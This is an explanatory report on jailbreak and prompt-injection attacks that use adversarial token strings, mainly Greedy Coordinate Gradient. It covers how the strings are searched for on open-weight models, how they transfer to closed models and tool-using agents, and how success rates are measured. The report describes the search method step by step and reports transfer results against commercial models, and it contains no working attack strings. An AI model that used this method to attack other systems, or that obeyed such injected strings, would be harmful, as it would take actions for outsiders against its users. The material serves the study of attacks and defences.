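# Adversarial strings optimised on open models and transferred to closed LLM agents

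## Language models, agents and what an attacker can see

An adversarial string is a sequence of tokens (the short pieces of text a language model operates on), found by automated search, that makes a model produce an output the searcher chose. It often looks like gibberish to people. Many of the search methods need the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, which developers publish for open-weight models but not for closed products such as ChatGPT. An attacker can still run the search on an open-weight model and then try the string on a closed product. Researchers call it transfer when the string works there too, as it sometimes does. Transfer matters most when the product is an agent, a language model connected to software that can send email, fetch web pages or run code, because the string can then make the agent take actions as well as produce text.

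### Tokens and next-token probabilities

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. An English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*. Cuts can fall inside a word. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows the phrase "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". A leading space or a capital letter changes the token, so " red", " Red" and "Red" are three different tokens. Different models use different tokenizers, so two models can receive the same text as different sequences of numbers.

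From the sequence so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary that might come next. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Imprompter*, a study of attacks on commercial agents, write this as

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens already there. The weights fix the value of P for every possible sequence. To generate text, software picks a next token (the most probable one, or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities), adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

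The probability of a whole reply y₁, …, yₘ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Anyone who holds a model's weights can calculate exactly how probable a reply is after a particular input, even if the model has never given that reply. This is very useful in a search for adversarial strings, because an attacker can tell whether a failed attempt came closer than the previous one, which they couldn't learn from the model's replies alone.

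### What training does to the probabilities

Developers set the weights in stages. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large text collection, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers then train it further. The part of this further training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests is called alignment training.

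One common recipe starts with example answers written by people, which the model learns to reproduce. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. Direct preference optimization, a newer alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers typically combine example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026).

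Alignment training can change a model's behaviour a great deal with little computation. Türkoğlu cites figures for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. The example-answer and reinforcement-learning stages of the largest version took about 65 units of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3, the model it was built on. Yet people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The ratio of alignment to pre-training computation is probably quite different for current models, since developers now put much more computation into reinforcement learning.

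The goal of this training is a set of behaviours that some developers write down. OpenAI (2025) publishes a long document, the Model Spec, which includes categories of request that a model should refuse whoever asks, and adds that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Part of the reason such a gap can exist is that alignment training does not install a separate rule-checker inside the model. It adjusts the same weights that produce everything else. A refusal is a reply that training has made probable after a certain kind of input, and a different input can in principle make it improbable again. (Developers can also put separate filters around a model.)

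### One sequence for everybody's text

The model behind a chat product receives the company's hidden instructions, the user's questions and its own replies as a single sequence of tokens, even though the product appears to keep them separate. A formatting rule called a chat template joins the messages and inserts special tokens that mark where each one starts and whose it is. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that the chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". Templates can differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model but use different tokens to mark a user's turn, and either model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones.

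The markers also indicate which instructions take precedence. The template for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (OpenAI, 2025) ranks five roles in a fixed order, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool (text returned by other software). If instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher role. The Model Spec goes further and gives tool outputs no authority, so a model should treat an instruction inside a web page as information about the page.

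Nothing in the design of the network enforces this order. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only the markers distinguish a system instruction from a retrieved email, and the model processes both through the same mechanism. The model has to learn to respect the markers in training, and it learns this imperfectly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to recognise each role from a model's internal activity. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style and marker disagreed. The classifiers mostly identified text that sounded like a user as user text, even inside markers for tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers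 measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Those attacks used readable language, and it is less clear that role confusion also explains attacks that use gibberish.

### How an agent turns text into action

A language model cannot open a web page or send an email. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." An agent therefore has two parts, the model and a piece of ordinary software around it, which Fu and colleagues call the runtime environment. The runtime scans the model's output for text in an agreed format, a tool call, and executes whatever the call specifies. OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates the cycle with a question about the weather in Paris:

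1. The application sends the model the user's question, along with a description of a weather tool that takes a location.
2. The model produces a tool call that names the weather tool and gives "Paris" as the location.
3. The application runs the lookup.
4. It sends the result, 25 degrees, back to the model together with everything that came before.
5. The model produces a sentence for the user: the weather in Paris today is 25C.

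A longer task repeats the middle steps many times, and the sequence grows with each round. The tool's description is also text, which OpenAI's software inserts into the system message.

The format of a tool call varies by developer. Some models write something like a line of Python, some write a structured record in a format called JSON, and others write tags like those in a web page. Image markup is a less obvious kind of tool call. Many chat products display an image when the model writes a short piece of markup containing the image's web address. The user's browser has to contact that address to load the image, so the model can cause a request to an outside server by writing the markup. The runtime normally hides all of this syntax from the user.

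In this design, whoever controls the model's output controls the tools. The runtime reacts to the form of the text, so unless its developer has added further checks, such as asking the user to confirm, it runs a well-formed call whether the user's question or a stranger's string led to it. Some of these actions are hard to undo; the Model Spec mentions sending an email and deleting a file.

### Gradients, and why they need the weights

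The formula f(a, b) = a²b has the value 12 at a = 2 and b = 3. Raising a by 0.01 increases the value by about 0.12, while raising b by 0.01 increases it by 0.04. Per unit of change, the effects are 12 and 4, and the pair (12, 4) is the gradient of f at that point. It shows which input to change, and in which direction, to get the largest change in the output.

A language model is also a formula, with billions of constants (the weights) in place of the exponent 2. It first converts each token into a long list of numbers, and its output can be reduced to one number of interest, such as the probability of a particular reply. With the weights held fixed, the gradient has one entry for each input number, giving the rate at which the probability would change if that number changed slightly. Developers use the same calculus in training to find how the output would change if the weights changed.

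Computers calculate all the entries of the gradient at once by working backward from the output through the network's layers and multiplying their effects together. Each layer's effect depends on its weights, so the calculation needs them. An attacker without the weights can try changes one at a time and watch the result, but the number of possible changes is large. The gpt-oss tokenizer has a vocabulary of roughly 200,000 tokens, so a 20-token string has about four million variants that differ from it in a single token.

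A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but tokens are discrete, so there is no token 0.01 of the way from "cat" to "dog". Swapping one token for another is a big change, and the gradient only roughly predicts which swaps will help. Search methods therefore have to check these predictions by running the model, as does Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the 2023 method that most later work builds on.

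### Degrees of access

Researchers describe an attacker partly by what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute its gradients and exact output probabilities. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Hofer and colleagues treat knowledge of the surrounding system separately from access to the model. They assume that even a black-box attacker knows the agent's tools and prompt format, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers on attacks, of which 9 assumed white-box access and 28 assumed black-box access.

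Many real situations fall between these and are usually called gray-box. In some, the attacker sees partial outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some providers return the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens along with the text, with cutoffs that differ by provider. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained such probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other closed services it tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

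In another kind of case, a company may take a published model, train it further on its own data, and sell access to the result while keeping the new weights private. The attacker then has white-box access to the original model and black-box access to the product. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of a different type of attack, treats a similar case as one of the more realistic settings. Fu and colleagues build on this setting because many commercial products started from open-weight models.

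| Situation | What the attacker can see | Gradients of the product itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight model | Weights, all probabilities, text | Yes |
| Closed product built on a published model | Weights of the parent; text from the product | No, only the parent's |
| Closed product that returns some probabilities | Text and a few likely next tokens | No |
| Closed product that returns text only | Text | No |

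In the lower three rows, an attacker who wants to use gradients must compute them on another model and hope that the result carries over. One practical advantage is that the search happens on the attacker's own computers, where the product's developer cannot watch for a flood of strange queries.

### Who the attacker is, and how the string arrives

Jailbreaks and prompt injections use many of the same techniques but have different victims. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a cinema's developer might forbid its chatbot to reveal endings, and a customer might get one anyway by asking for a bedtime story about a detective who has just seen the film. A prompt injection comes from an outsider whose text reaches the model, and the user is the victim. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a recipe page on which the page's owner has written that AI systems should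 finish every summary with a poem about turnips. The injection succeeds if the agent includes the poem.

People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often enough that the programmer Simon Willison wrote a post on the difference, "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). Usage still varies. Hofer and colleagues also use "direct" prompt injection for cases where users override a product's system instructions, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as injections. For agents, the most useful distinction seems to be who the victim is, because a prompt injection can succeed by requesting an ordinary action, such as sending an email, that a model would not normally refuse.

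Fu and colleagues describe several ways an outsider can get a string to an agent. The attacker can post it on a site where people exchange useful prompts, with a false description of what it does, or share it on social media as a curiosity to try. In both cases the user pastes the string in. The attacker can also place it in a web page that the user later asks an agent to summarise, or in an unsolicited email that arrives before the user asks for a digest of the inbox. The agent then fetches the string itself, and the user may never look at it.

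The route affects how much authority the string has in the conversation. Text from a web page or an email normally arrives as tool output, which a model trained on something like the Model Spec should not obey. A pasted prompt arrives in the user's message with the user's authority, so the order of roles gives the model no reason to distrust it. But a person has to be willing to paste it, and may well refuse if the string looks like gibberish or its text makes clear what it will do.

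Whichever of these routes the attacker uses, an attacker who searched on an open-weight model is relying on the closed model to react to the string in the same way, even though it has different weights and perhaps a different tokenizer, chat template and alignment training. Often it does not, and there is no obvious reason why it should. This raises the question of when and why a string found on one model works on another.

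## How gradients are used to find an adversarial string

To search for an adversarial string, an attacker first chooses the output, y, that the model should produce. The attacker usually controls only part of the input. The chat template, the system message and the rest of the conversation stay the same, and the string fills a certain number of positions among them. If x stands for the whole input with the string in place, the attacker tries to make the following number, the loss, as small as possible:

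L(x) = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y after x, and log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.10 gives 2.30, and one in a million gives 13.8. An adversarial string is a choice of tokens for the free positions that minimises L. In practice nobody can confirm that a string has the lowest possible loss, and an attacker can stop once the loss is low enough for the model to produce y. The definition does not require y to be harmful.

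Researchers use the loss instead of the probability partly because the logarithm turns products into sums. If y has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the probability of y is 0.10 and its loss is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. The loss also makes progress visible when y is still very unlikely. A change that raises the probability of y from one in a billion to one in a million makes no noticeable difference to the model's replies, but it lowers the loss from 20.7 to 13.8.

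### Why text is harder to optimise than images

Some models accept images as well as text, and this search is fairly easy for images because a pixel can be made very slightly brighter or darker. An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, shift each pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried this on several open models that accept images. They started from random noise, aimed for toxic phrases chosen in advance, and succeeded 100% of the time.

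Text doesn't allow such small steps. Trying every string is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens gives about 10¹⁰⁶ strings of 20 tokens. Carlini and colleagues tested two existing text searches on Vicuna, an open chat model whose training discouraged toxic output, and the better one succeeded in at most 8% of cases.

Either Vicuna was robust, or the searches were too weak to find strings that did exist. To find out which, the researchers used GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to build test cases with known solutions. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", a closing bracket becomes likely. By brute force, they tried up to a million preceding texts for each such word and collected cases where they knew that some text would produce a rare next token. The better of the two searches failed on nearly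 90% of these cases, and on about 69% when it could use ten times as many tokens.

The low success rate on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger text search might break alignment-trained models, and a stronger search did so later that year.

### Estimating every swap at once

The stronger search relied on an estimate that *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had used against a much simpler kind of network, one that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four categories. The same estimate works for tokens.

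Using gradients to find an adversarial string depends on writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of five tokens, for example, token number 3 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A language model's first step is to look up each token's row in a large table of numbers. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives exactly the same row. A gradient can be computed for this multiplication but not for the lookup.

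The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, including all those that are not in the text. Replacing token a with token b changes a's entry in the vector from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

(gradient entry for b) − (gradient entry for a)

One backward pass through the network computes these entries for every position, which gives an estimate for every possible single-token swap. Getting exact values would take a separate run of the model for each swap.

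These estimates can be badly wrong because the slope of the loss at the current text may not hold all the way to a different token.

The attacker in HotFlip instead wanted to raise the loss on the correct category, so that the network would pick any wrong one, but the calculation is the same as above with the sign reversed. In one example, changing a single letter in a sentence about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, moved the network from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". When the estimate guided a search over several changes, the attack fooled the network on more than 90% of stories, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. For swaps of whole words, the researchers required each new word to preserve the sentence's meaning, and they found adversarial versions of only 2% of the test sentences. Later searches for adversarial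 strings mostly dropped this rule, since a string that the attacker adds to a text has no meaning to preserve.

### From one input to many, and from estimates to tests

A HotFlip attack altered one particular text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used gradients to find a short sequence of tokens that an attacker could add to any input.

The next step came from *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which studied what language models learn in pre-training, not how to attack them. It turned tasks into fill-in-the-blank problems. For example, it followed a film review with a few extra tokens and a blank, then checked whether the model filled in a positive or a negative word. It used gradients to choose the extra tokens, which were the same for every review.

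Their search chose a position and used the gradient to shortlist the most promising tokens for it. It then ran the model on each shortlisted token and kept the one that gave the highest probability of the right answer. The gradient only had to produce a good shortlist, since a wrong estimate would waste just one test. With the resulting tokens, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The best set of tokens was a jumble of unrelated words that a person would be unlikely to write. Much the same procedure, with a different target, produces an adversarial string.

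Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, who included two of the researchers behind the failed text searches on Vicuna, adapted this procedure to chat models. They called their version Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every position in the string.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss.
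3. Pick a random sample of single-token swaps from all the shortlists, and run the model on each to get its exact loss.
4. Keep the version with the lowest loss, and start the next round from it.

In GCG's name, "coordinate" refers to the positions, which the search changes one at a time, and "greedy" means that it takes the best swap it finds without planning ahead. AutoPrompt picks one position before each round of tests, while GCG compares swaps across all positions. This doesn't increase the number of tests. Zou and colleagues call it a "seemingly minor change" but found that it made a large difference.

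### A worked example

Suppose that the target is the harmless one-token reply "yes". With the current string, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10, so the loss is 2.30. At one position, the gradient entry is 0.4 for the current word, −0.8 for word A and −0.5 for word B. (All the numbers here are invented.) The estimated change in the loss is −0.8 − 0.4 = −1.2 for word A, and −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9 for word B. Both words go on the shortlist, with A ahead. The search then runs the model once with each word in place:

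| Replacement | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Probability of "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word A | −1.2 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.14 |
| Word B | −0.9 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

The gradient greatly overestimated the improvement from A and slightly underestimated the improvement from B. A search that relied on the estimates alone would choose A and reach a probability of 0.14, whereas GCG keeps B and reaches 0.30.

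The string may not work yet. If "no" has a probability of 0.60, software that always picks the most probable token will still output "no". The search therefore continues from the new string. It computes the gradient again because changing one token changes the estimates for all the others.

The search can also get stuck because it keeps only the best single swap, so it can miss two words that would help a lot together but do nothing separately. The result also depends on chance, since each round tests a random sample. Cardoso and colleagues, who applied GCG to a different problem, found that runs from the same starting text often ended with quite different scores.

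### Why the target was only the opening of an answer

For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues targeted an opening sentence rather than the whole forbidden answer. In that sentence, the model agrees to the request and repeats it, for example "Sure, here is" followed by what the user asked for.

The researchers objected to targeting a full answer for two reasons. A request has many possible good answers, and the one the attacker writes down may be very unlikely to come from this model, even if the model would comply. A full answer also fits only one request, while the researchers wanted a single string that would work with many. A sentence agreeing to the request is easy to adapt to each one.

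There is also a practical reason to target the opening of a reply, which Carlini and colleagues had given for their own experiments. To judge a complete reply, an attacker has to let the model generate it one token at a time and then work backward through all of those steps to get a gradient, whereas checking the probability of a short, known opening takes a single run of the model.

All this is useful only if the rest of the answer follows from the opening. It often does, because the opening becomes part of the text the model continues, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows a sentence that agrees to help. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that began with harmful output went on to produce more without further interference, and Zou and colleagues describe the opening as switching the model into a kind of "mode".

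The target opening has to be specific, however. If it were just "Sure", the search might find a string that means something like "Nevermind, tell me a joke", which makes "Sure" very likely but leads the model to tell a joke instead of answering the original request. Repeating the request in the target keeps the reply on the subject.

Even with a specific target, a low loss doesn't guarantee success. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* that a model may produce the agreeing sentence and then refuse anyway. Carlini and colleagues saw something similar when Vicuna produced the toxic phrase they wanted and then added that it was only kidding. The loss measures only the probability of the opening, so researchers have to check the full reply, or what an agent did, to know whether an attack worked.

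### What GCG achieved on the models it searched

Zou and colleagues tested GCG with white-box access to two open-weight chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the hardest test, the model had to produce a specific harmful string exactly. The researchers used 100 strings from a collection in which the average length was 16 tokens. In the other tests, any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request counted as a success. AutoPrompt was the best of the three older methods compared, and the other two never produced an exact string.

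| Test | Vicuna-7B: GCG | Vicuna-7B: AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat: GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat: AutoPrompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact harmful string | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Compliance, with a separate string for each request | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| Compliance with 100 new requests, using one string for all | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

(One sentence in the paper gives 55% instead of 57%.)

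The exact-string results show how much the search controlled the output, because a model can comply with a request in many ways but will almost never produce a particular 16-token sequence by accident. For compliance, AutoPrompt did nearly as well as GCG on Vicuna. GCG did much better only on Llama-2, mainly when one string had to work for many requests.

In the last row, a single string optimised on 25 requests together worked on 84% of new requests on Llama-2, while strings optimised separately for each request worked on only 56%. This is surprising because the separate strings were tailored to their requests. Hofer and colleagues saw a much smaller difference in the same direction in their agent experiments, and they suggest that optimising over many tasks may help the search escape dead ends.

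Both models are small and date from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current model would do. But they settled the question Carlini and colleagues had left open, by showing that an automatic text search could reliably break at least some models with alignment training. Zou and colleagues also reported that some of the strings worked on closed models, which is the main reason the paper became well known.

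### Whether the gradient matters

GCG and its relatives use the gradient only to choose candidates, then use an exact test to select which ones to keep. A search could also get its candidates in other ways, including at random. People usually call these attacks "gradient-based" because of the history described above, but the name makes the gradient sound more essential than it is.

Cardoso and colleagues measured how good the gradient's proposed swaps are. They wanted to interpret a model, so they searched for text that would activate a feature as strongly as possible, rather than text that would produce a given output. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to correspond to a particular concept. For 50 features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, they recorded which swaps improved the text and where the gradient had ranked them.

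Among the token swaps on the gradient's shortlist, those near the top were not much more likely to help than those near the bottom, but they included a disproportionate share of the large improvements. The gradient also ranked many useful swaps poorly, as the researchers found when they took candidates from the model's own next-token predictions instead. The worst-ranked of these useful swaps were mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient is therefore an informative but noisy guide. It may be less noisy when the goal is an output rather than a feature's activation, because some features respond to only one or two tokens and are unusually hard to find.

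Hofer and colleagues tested how much the gradient contributes to prompt injection. They ran GCG against an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in two of their four simulated settings, a team chat and an office workspace. They then ran it again with replacement tokens proposed at random and everything else unchanged. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the gradient version in about 25%. At least one of four separate searches succeeded on about 67% of tasks with the random version and about 50% with the gradient version.

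The test covered only one small model and a few dozen tasks, so it does not establish that random proposals are better, and Hofer and colleagues call the two success rates comparable. But the gradient gave no visible advantage, and the test would have shown a large one. The researchers attribute this to the loss changing so irregularly from one string to the next that the local slope is of little use.

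Nurlanov and colleagues found a similar pattern in jailbreaks. They compared GCG with a simple random-swap search, giving both the same number of tests and the same string length. On the seven-billion-weight Llama-2 model, random swaps succeeded 42% of the time and GCG 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

Some evidence suggests that gradients do help. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four open-weight models with equal computation, and ranked them by the lowest loss each reached. The best method used gradients and had an average rank of about 3. A version of it with random numbers in place of the gradient averaged about 5, a larger gap than chance would easily explain. GCG averaged about 4.5, roughly the same as the random version. Gradients probably help a search that uses them well, which GCG doesn't seem to do. In 2017, Ebrahimi and colleagues found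 gradients far more effective than random character changes, but their target was a small classifier with an alphabet instead of a huge vocabulary.

The random searches in these studies still optimise, because each one repeatedly tests candidates on the model and keeps the best. When Hofer and colleagues put random characters around the attacker's instruction without any search, the attack was significantly less successful than GCG. In the worked example, a random search that happened to try words A and B would also have kept B, because the exact losses of 2.00 and 1.20 don't depend on how the words were proposed.

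GCG uses gradients to pick its candidates, but they are therefore a poor explanation of why it succeeds. Its success seems to depend on the exact loss. Nurlanov and colleagues' search requires the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so a company cannot rule out this kind of search just by keeping its gradients private. However, a closed product that returns probabilities for a few likely tokens reveals the loss only when the target token is among them.

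## What it means for a string to transfer

Zou and colleagues called their strings universal and transferable. A universal string works on many requests to the same model. A transferable string works on a target model other than the source model, the one on which the attacker optimised it. People who say that an attack "transfers" may mean that it works on new requests, on a model related to the source, or on a model with no obvious connection to it. A string can work in one of these cases and fail in another.

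Researchers also use "transfer" and "universal" differently. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) calls success on new requests "intra-model" transfer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) uses "universal" for a string that works on every model. By this report's definitions, many of the strings it tested were universal but did not transfer reliably.

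### New requests, related models and unrelated ones

New requests are usually the easiest of these tests to pass, as GCG's results on Vicuna and Llama-2 suggested. Meade and colleagues optimised strings on 25 requests and tried them on five sets of new ones, including one about hate speech, a topic the search had not covered. On four easily attacked models, the strings worked better on new requests from the original collection than on the 25 used in the search.

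A string may not depend much on the request it was made for. Ball and colleagues generated 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests, on each of four open models. Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

Success on a related model is harder to predict, partly because models can be related in several ways. They can belong to the same family, meaning one developer built them with much the same design, data and training. Zou and colleagues found that strings optimised on the smallest Vicuna model nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, but Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer in either direction between the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-Chat.

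Models from different developers can also be related. Vicuna's developers, for example, trained it on answers from ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suspect that this helped their strings work on GPT-3.5. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a closed model is related to an open one.

Transfer between two models also depends on which one the strings were optimised on. Ball and colleagues found that strings from a Llama 3.2 model worked better on a Qwen model than the reverse. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five open models and tried each model's strings on the other four. Standard GCG strings from the other models worked on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna, but on none of the requests to Llama-2. The strings that did best on Vicuna came from Llama-2, so transfer between these two models was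 one-way, even though both started from the same pre-trained Llama 2. A transfer rate therefore depends at least as much on how easy the target is to attack as on how similar the two models are.

### One string or any of several

Suppose that an attacker has three strings and that each succeeds on 40% of tasks. Their average success rate is 40%. A researcher could instead count a task as a success if at least one of the three strings works on it. If the successes are independent, all three strings fail on a task with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so together they cover 78.4% of tasks. If the strings all work on exactly the same tasks, together they cover only 40%. (If they overlap as little as possible, they cover every task.)

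Coverage is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can try every string and see the results, such as a user attempting a jailbreak. The average matters more when the attacker gets one chance, as with a string hidden in an email that an agent will read once.

Researchers sometimes report the result of the best string instead of either of these. Meade and colleagues repeated part of Zou and colleagues' experiment with three strings per model. On new requests to Llama-2, the best string succeeded 59.7% of the time and the average was 38.0%. On Vicuna, the best reached 93.3% and the average was 75.8%.

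The arithmetic is the same when an attacker repeats one request many times, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 90 independent tries have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). Comparisons between attacks can therefore be misleading when the attacks get different numbers of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison on a Llama-2 model, in which GCG scored 31% with one answer per request and a rival method scored 89% with 392.

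Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain requests, without any attack. They sent each of 160 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times, with the model's word choice set to be very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Some of the requests were fairly innocent, so this figure overstates how unsafe the model is. But it does mean that a high success rate over 50 tries may have little to do with the string.

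Repeated attempts help only if their results can differ. If the model always picks the most probable token, asking the same question a hundred times gives essentially the same answer each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-many figure then gives no information about what many real attempts would achieve.

### Which strings and requests to count

Many searches fail on the source model, and researchers have to decide whether to include those strings when they calculate the transfer rate. If 50 of 100 strings work on the source model, and only 10 of those 50 and none of the others work on the target, the transfer rate is 10% of all strings or 20% of the strings that worked on the source. The 20% figure isolates transfer, while the 10% figure describes the whole procedure, including its failed searches.

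In their 2026 tests of transfer to other agents, Hofer and colleagues counted only cases in which the string had worked on the source model. Meade and colleagues counted every string, including in their tests between two sizes of Llama-2. Strings optimised on the 13-billion-weight model raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, so there was hardly any success to transfer to the smaller model. The failure to transfer from the smaller model to the larger one is better evidence, since those strings sometimes worked on the smaller model.

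The choice of requests also affects measured transfer, because some models comply with harmful requests even without a string. Meade and colleagues therefore reported the increase in compliance over plain requests, while Ball and colleagues left out of their transfer charts any request that succeeds without a string.

Without such a correction, a result can look much stronger than it is. Eddoubi and colleagues report success rates of 52% to 73% on Vicuna, but they count a success if the string worked in either of two positions in the prompt. In their original position alone, the same strings succeeded on only 15% to 25% of requests. Their table has no row for plain requests, but in tests using the same collection, Meade and colleagues found that Vicuna answered 8% of plain requests harmfully, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it answered 24% harmfully. Some of these strings may therefore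 have added almost nothing in the original position.

### What counts as an answer

The simplest way to score a jailbreak is to search the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count the attack as a success if none appear. A stricter method asks a person or another language model whether the reply is actually harmful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores GCG both ways, as do Nguyen and colleagues. All of these tests attacked the same model that the strings were optimised on, so none involved transfer.

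| Model | Tested by | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tan and colleagues | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Tan and colleagues | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Nguyen and colleagues | 34% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | Nguyen and colleagues | 90% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Nguyen and colleagues | 74% | 28% |

The gap arises because a model can fail to refuse and still not answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the gap was largest for a different attack, which translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% when replies were checked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when the judge rated them. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish strings may have a similar problem, since they can lead a model to produce rambling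 text that a judge misclassifies as a harmful answer.

A judge can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack actually succeeds on 50% of requests to each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it mistakes more successes for failures on the first model and more failures for successes on the second, so it reports success rates of about 46% and 60%.

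Agents are easier to score in this respect, because a log shows whether the agent made the tool call that the attacker wanted.

Published results for the same attack vary widely even without transfer. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists reported success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B from 23.7% to 88%. It attributes the spread mainly to the randomness of the search, but differences in scoring probably contribute.

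### The 2023 results on closed models

Zou and colleagues' best-known experiment tested new requests and new models together. They optimised two strings on two Vicuna models, and a third on those models plus two models called Guanaco. Each search used 25 harmful requests. The researchers then tried the strings on closed models with 388 other requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded:

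| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three strings joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
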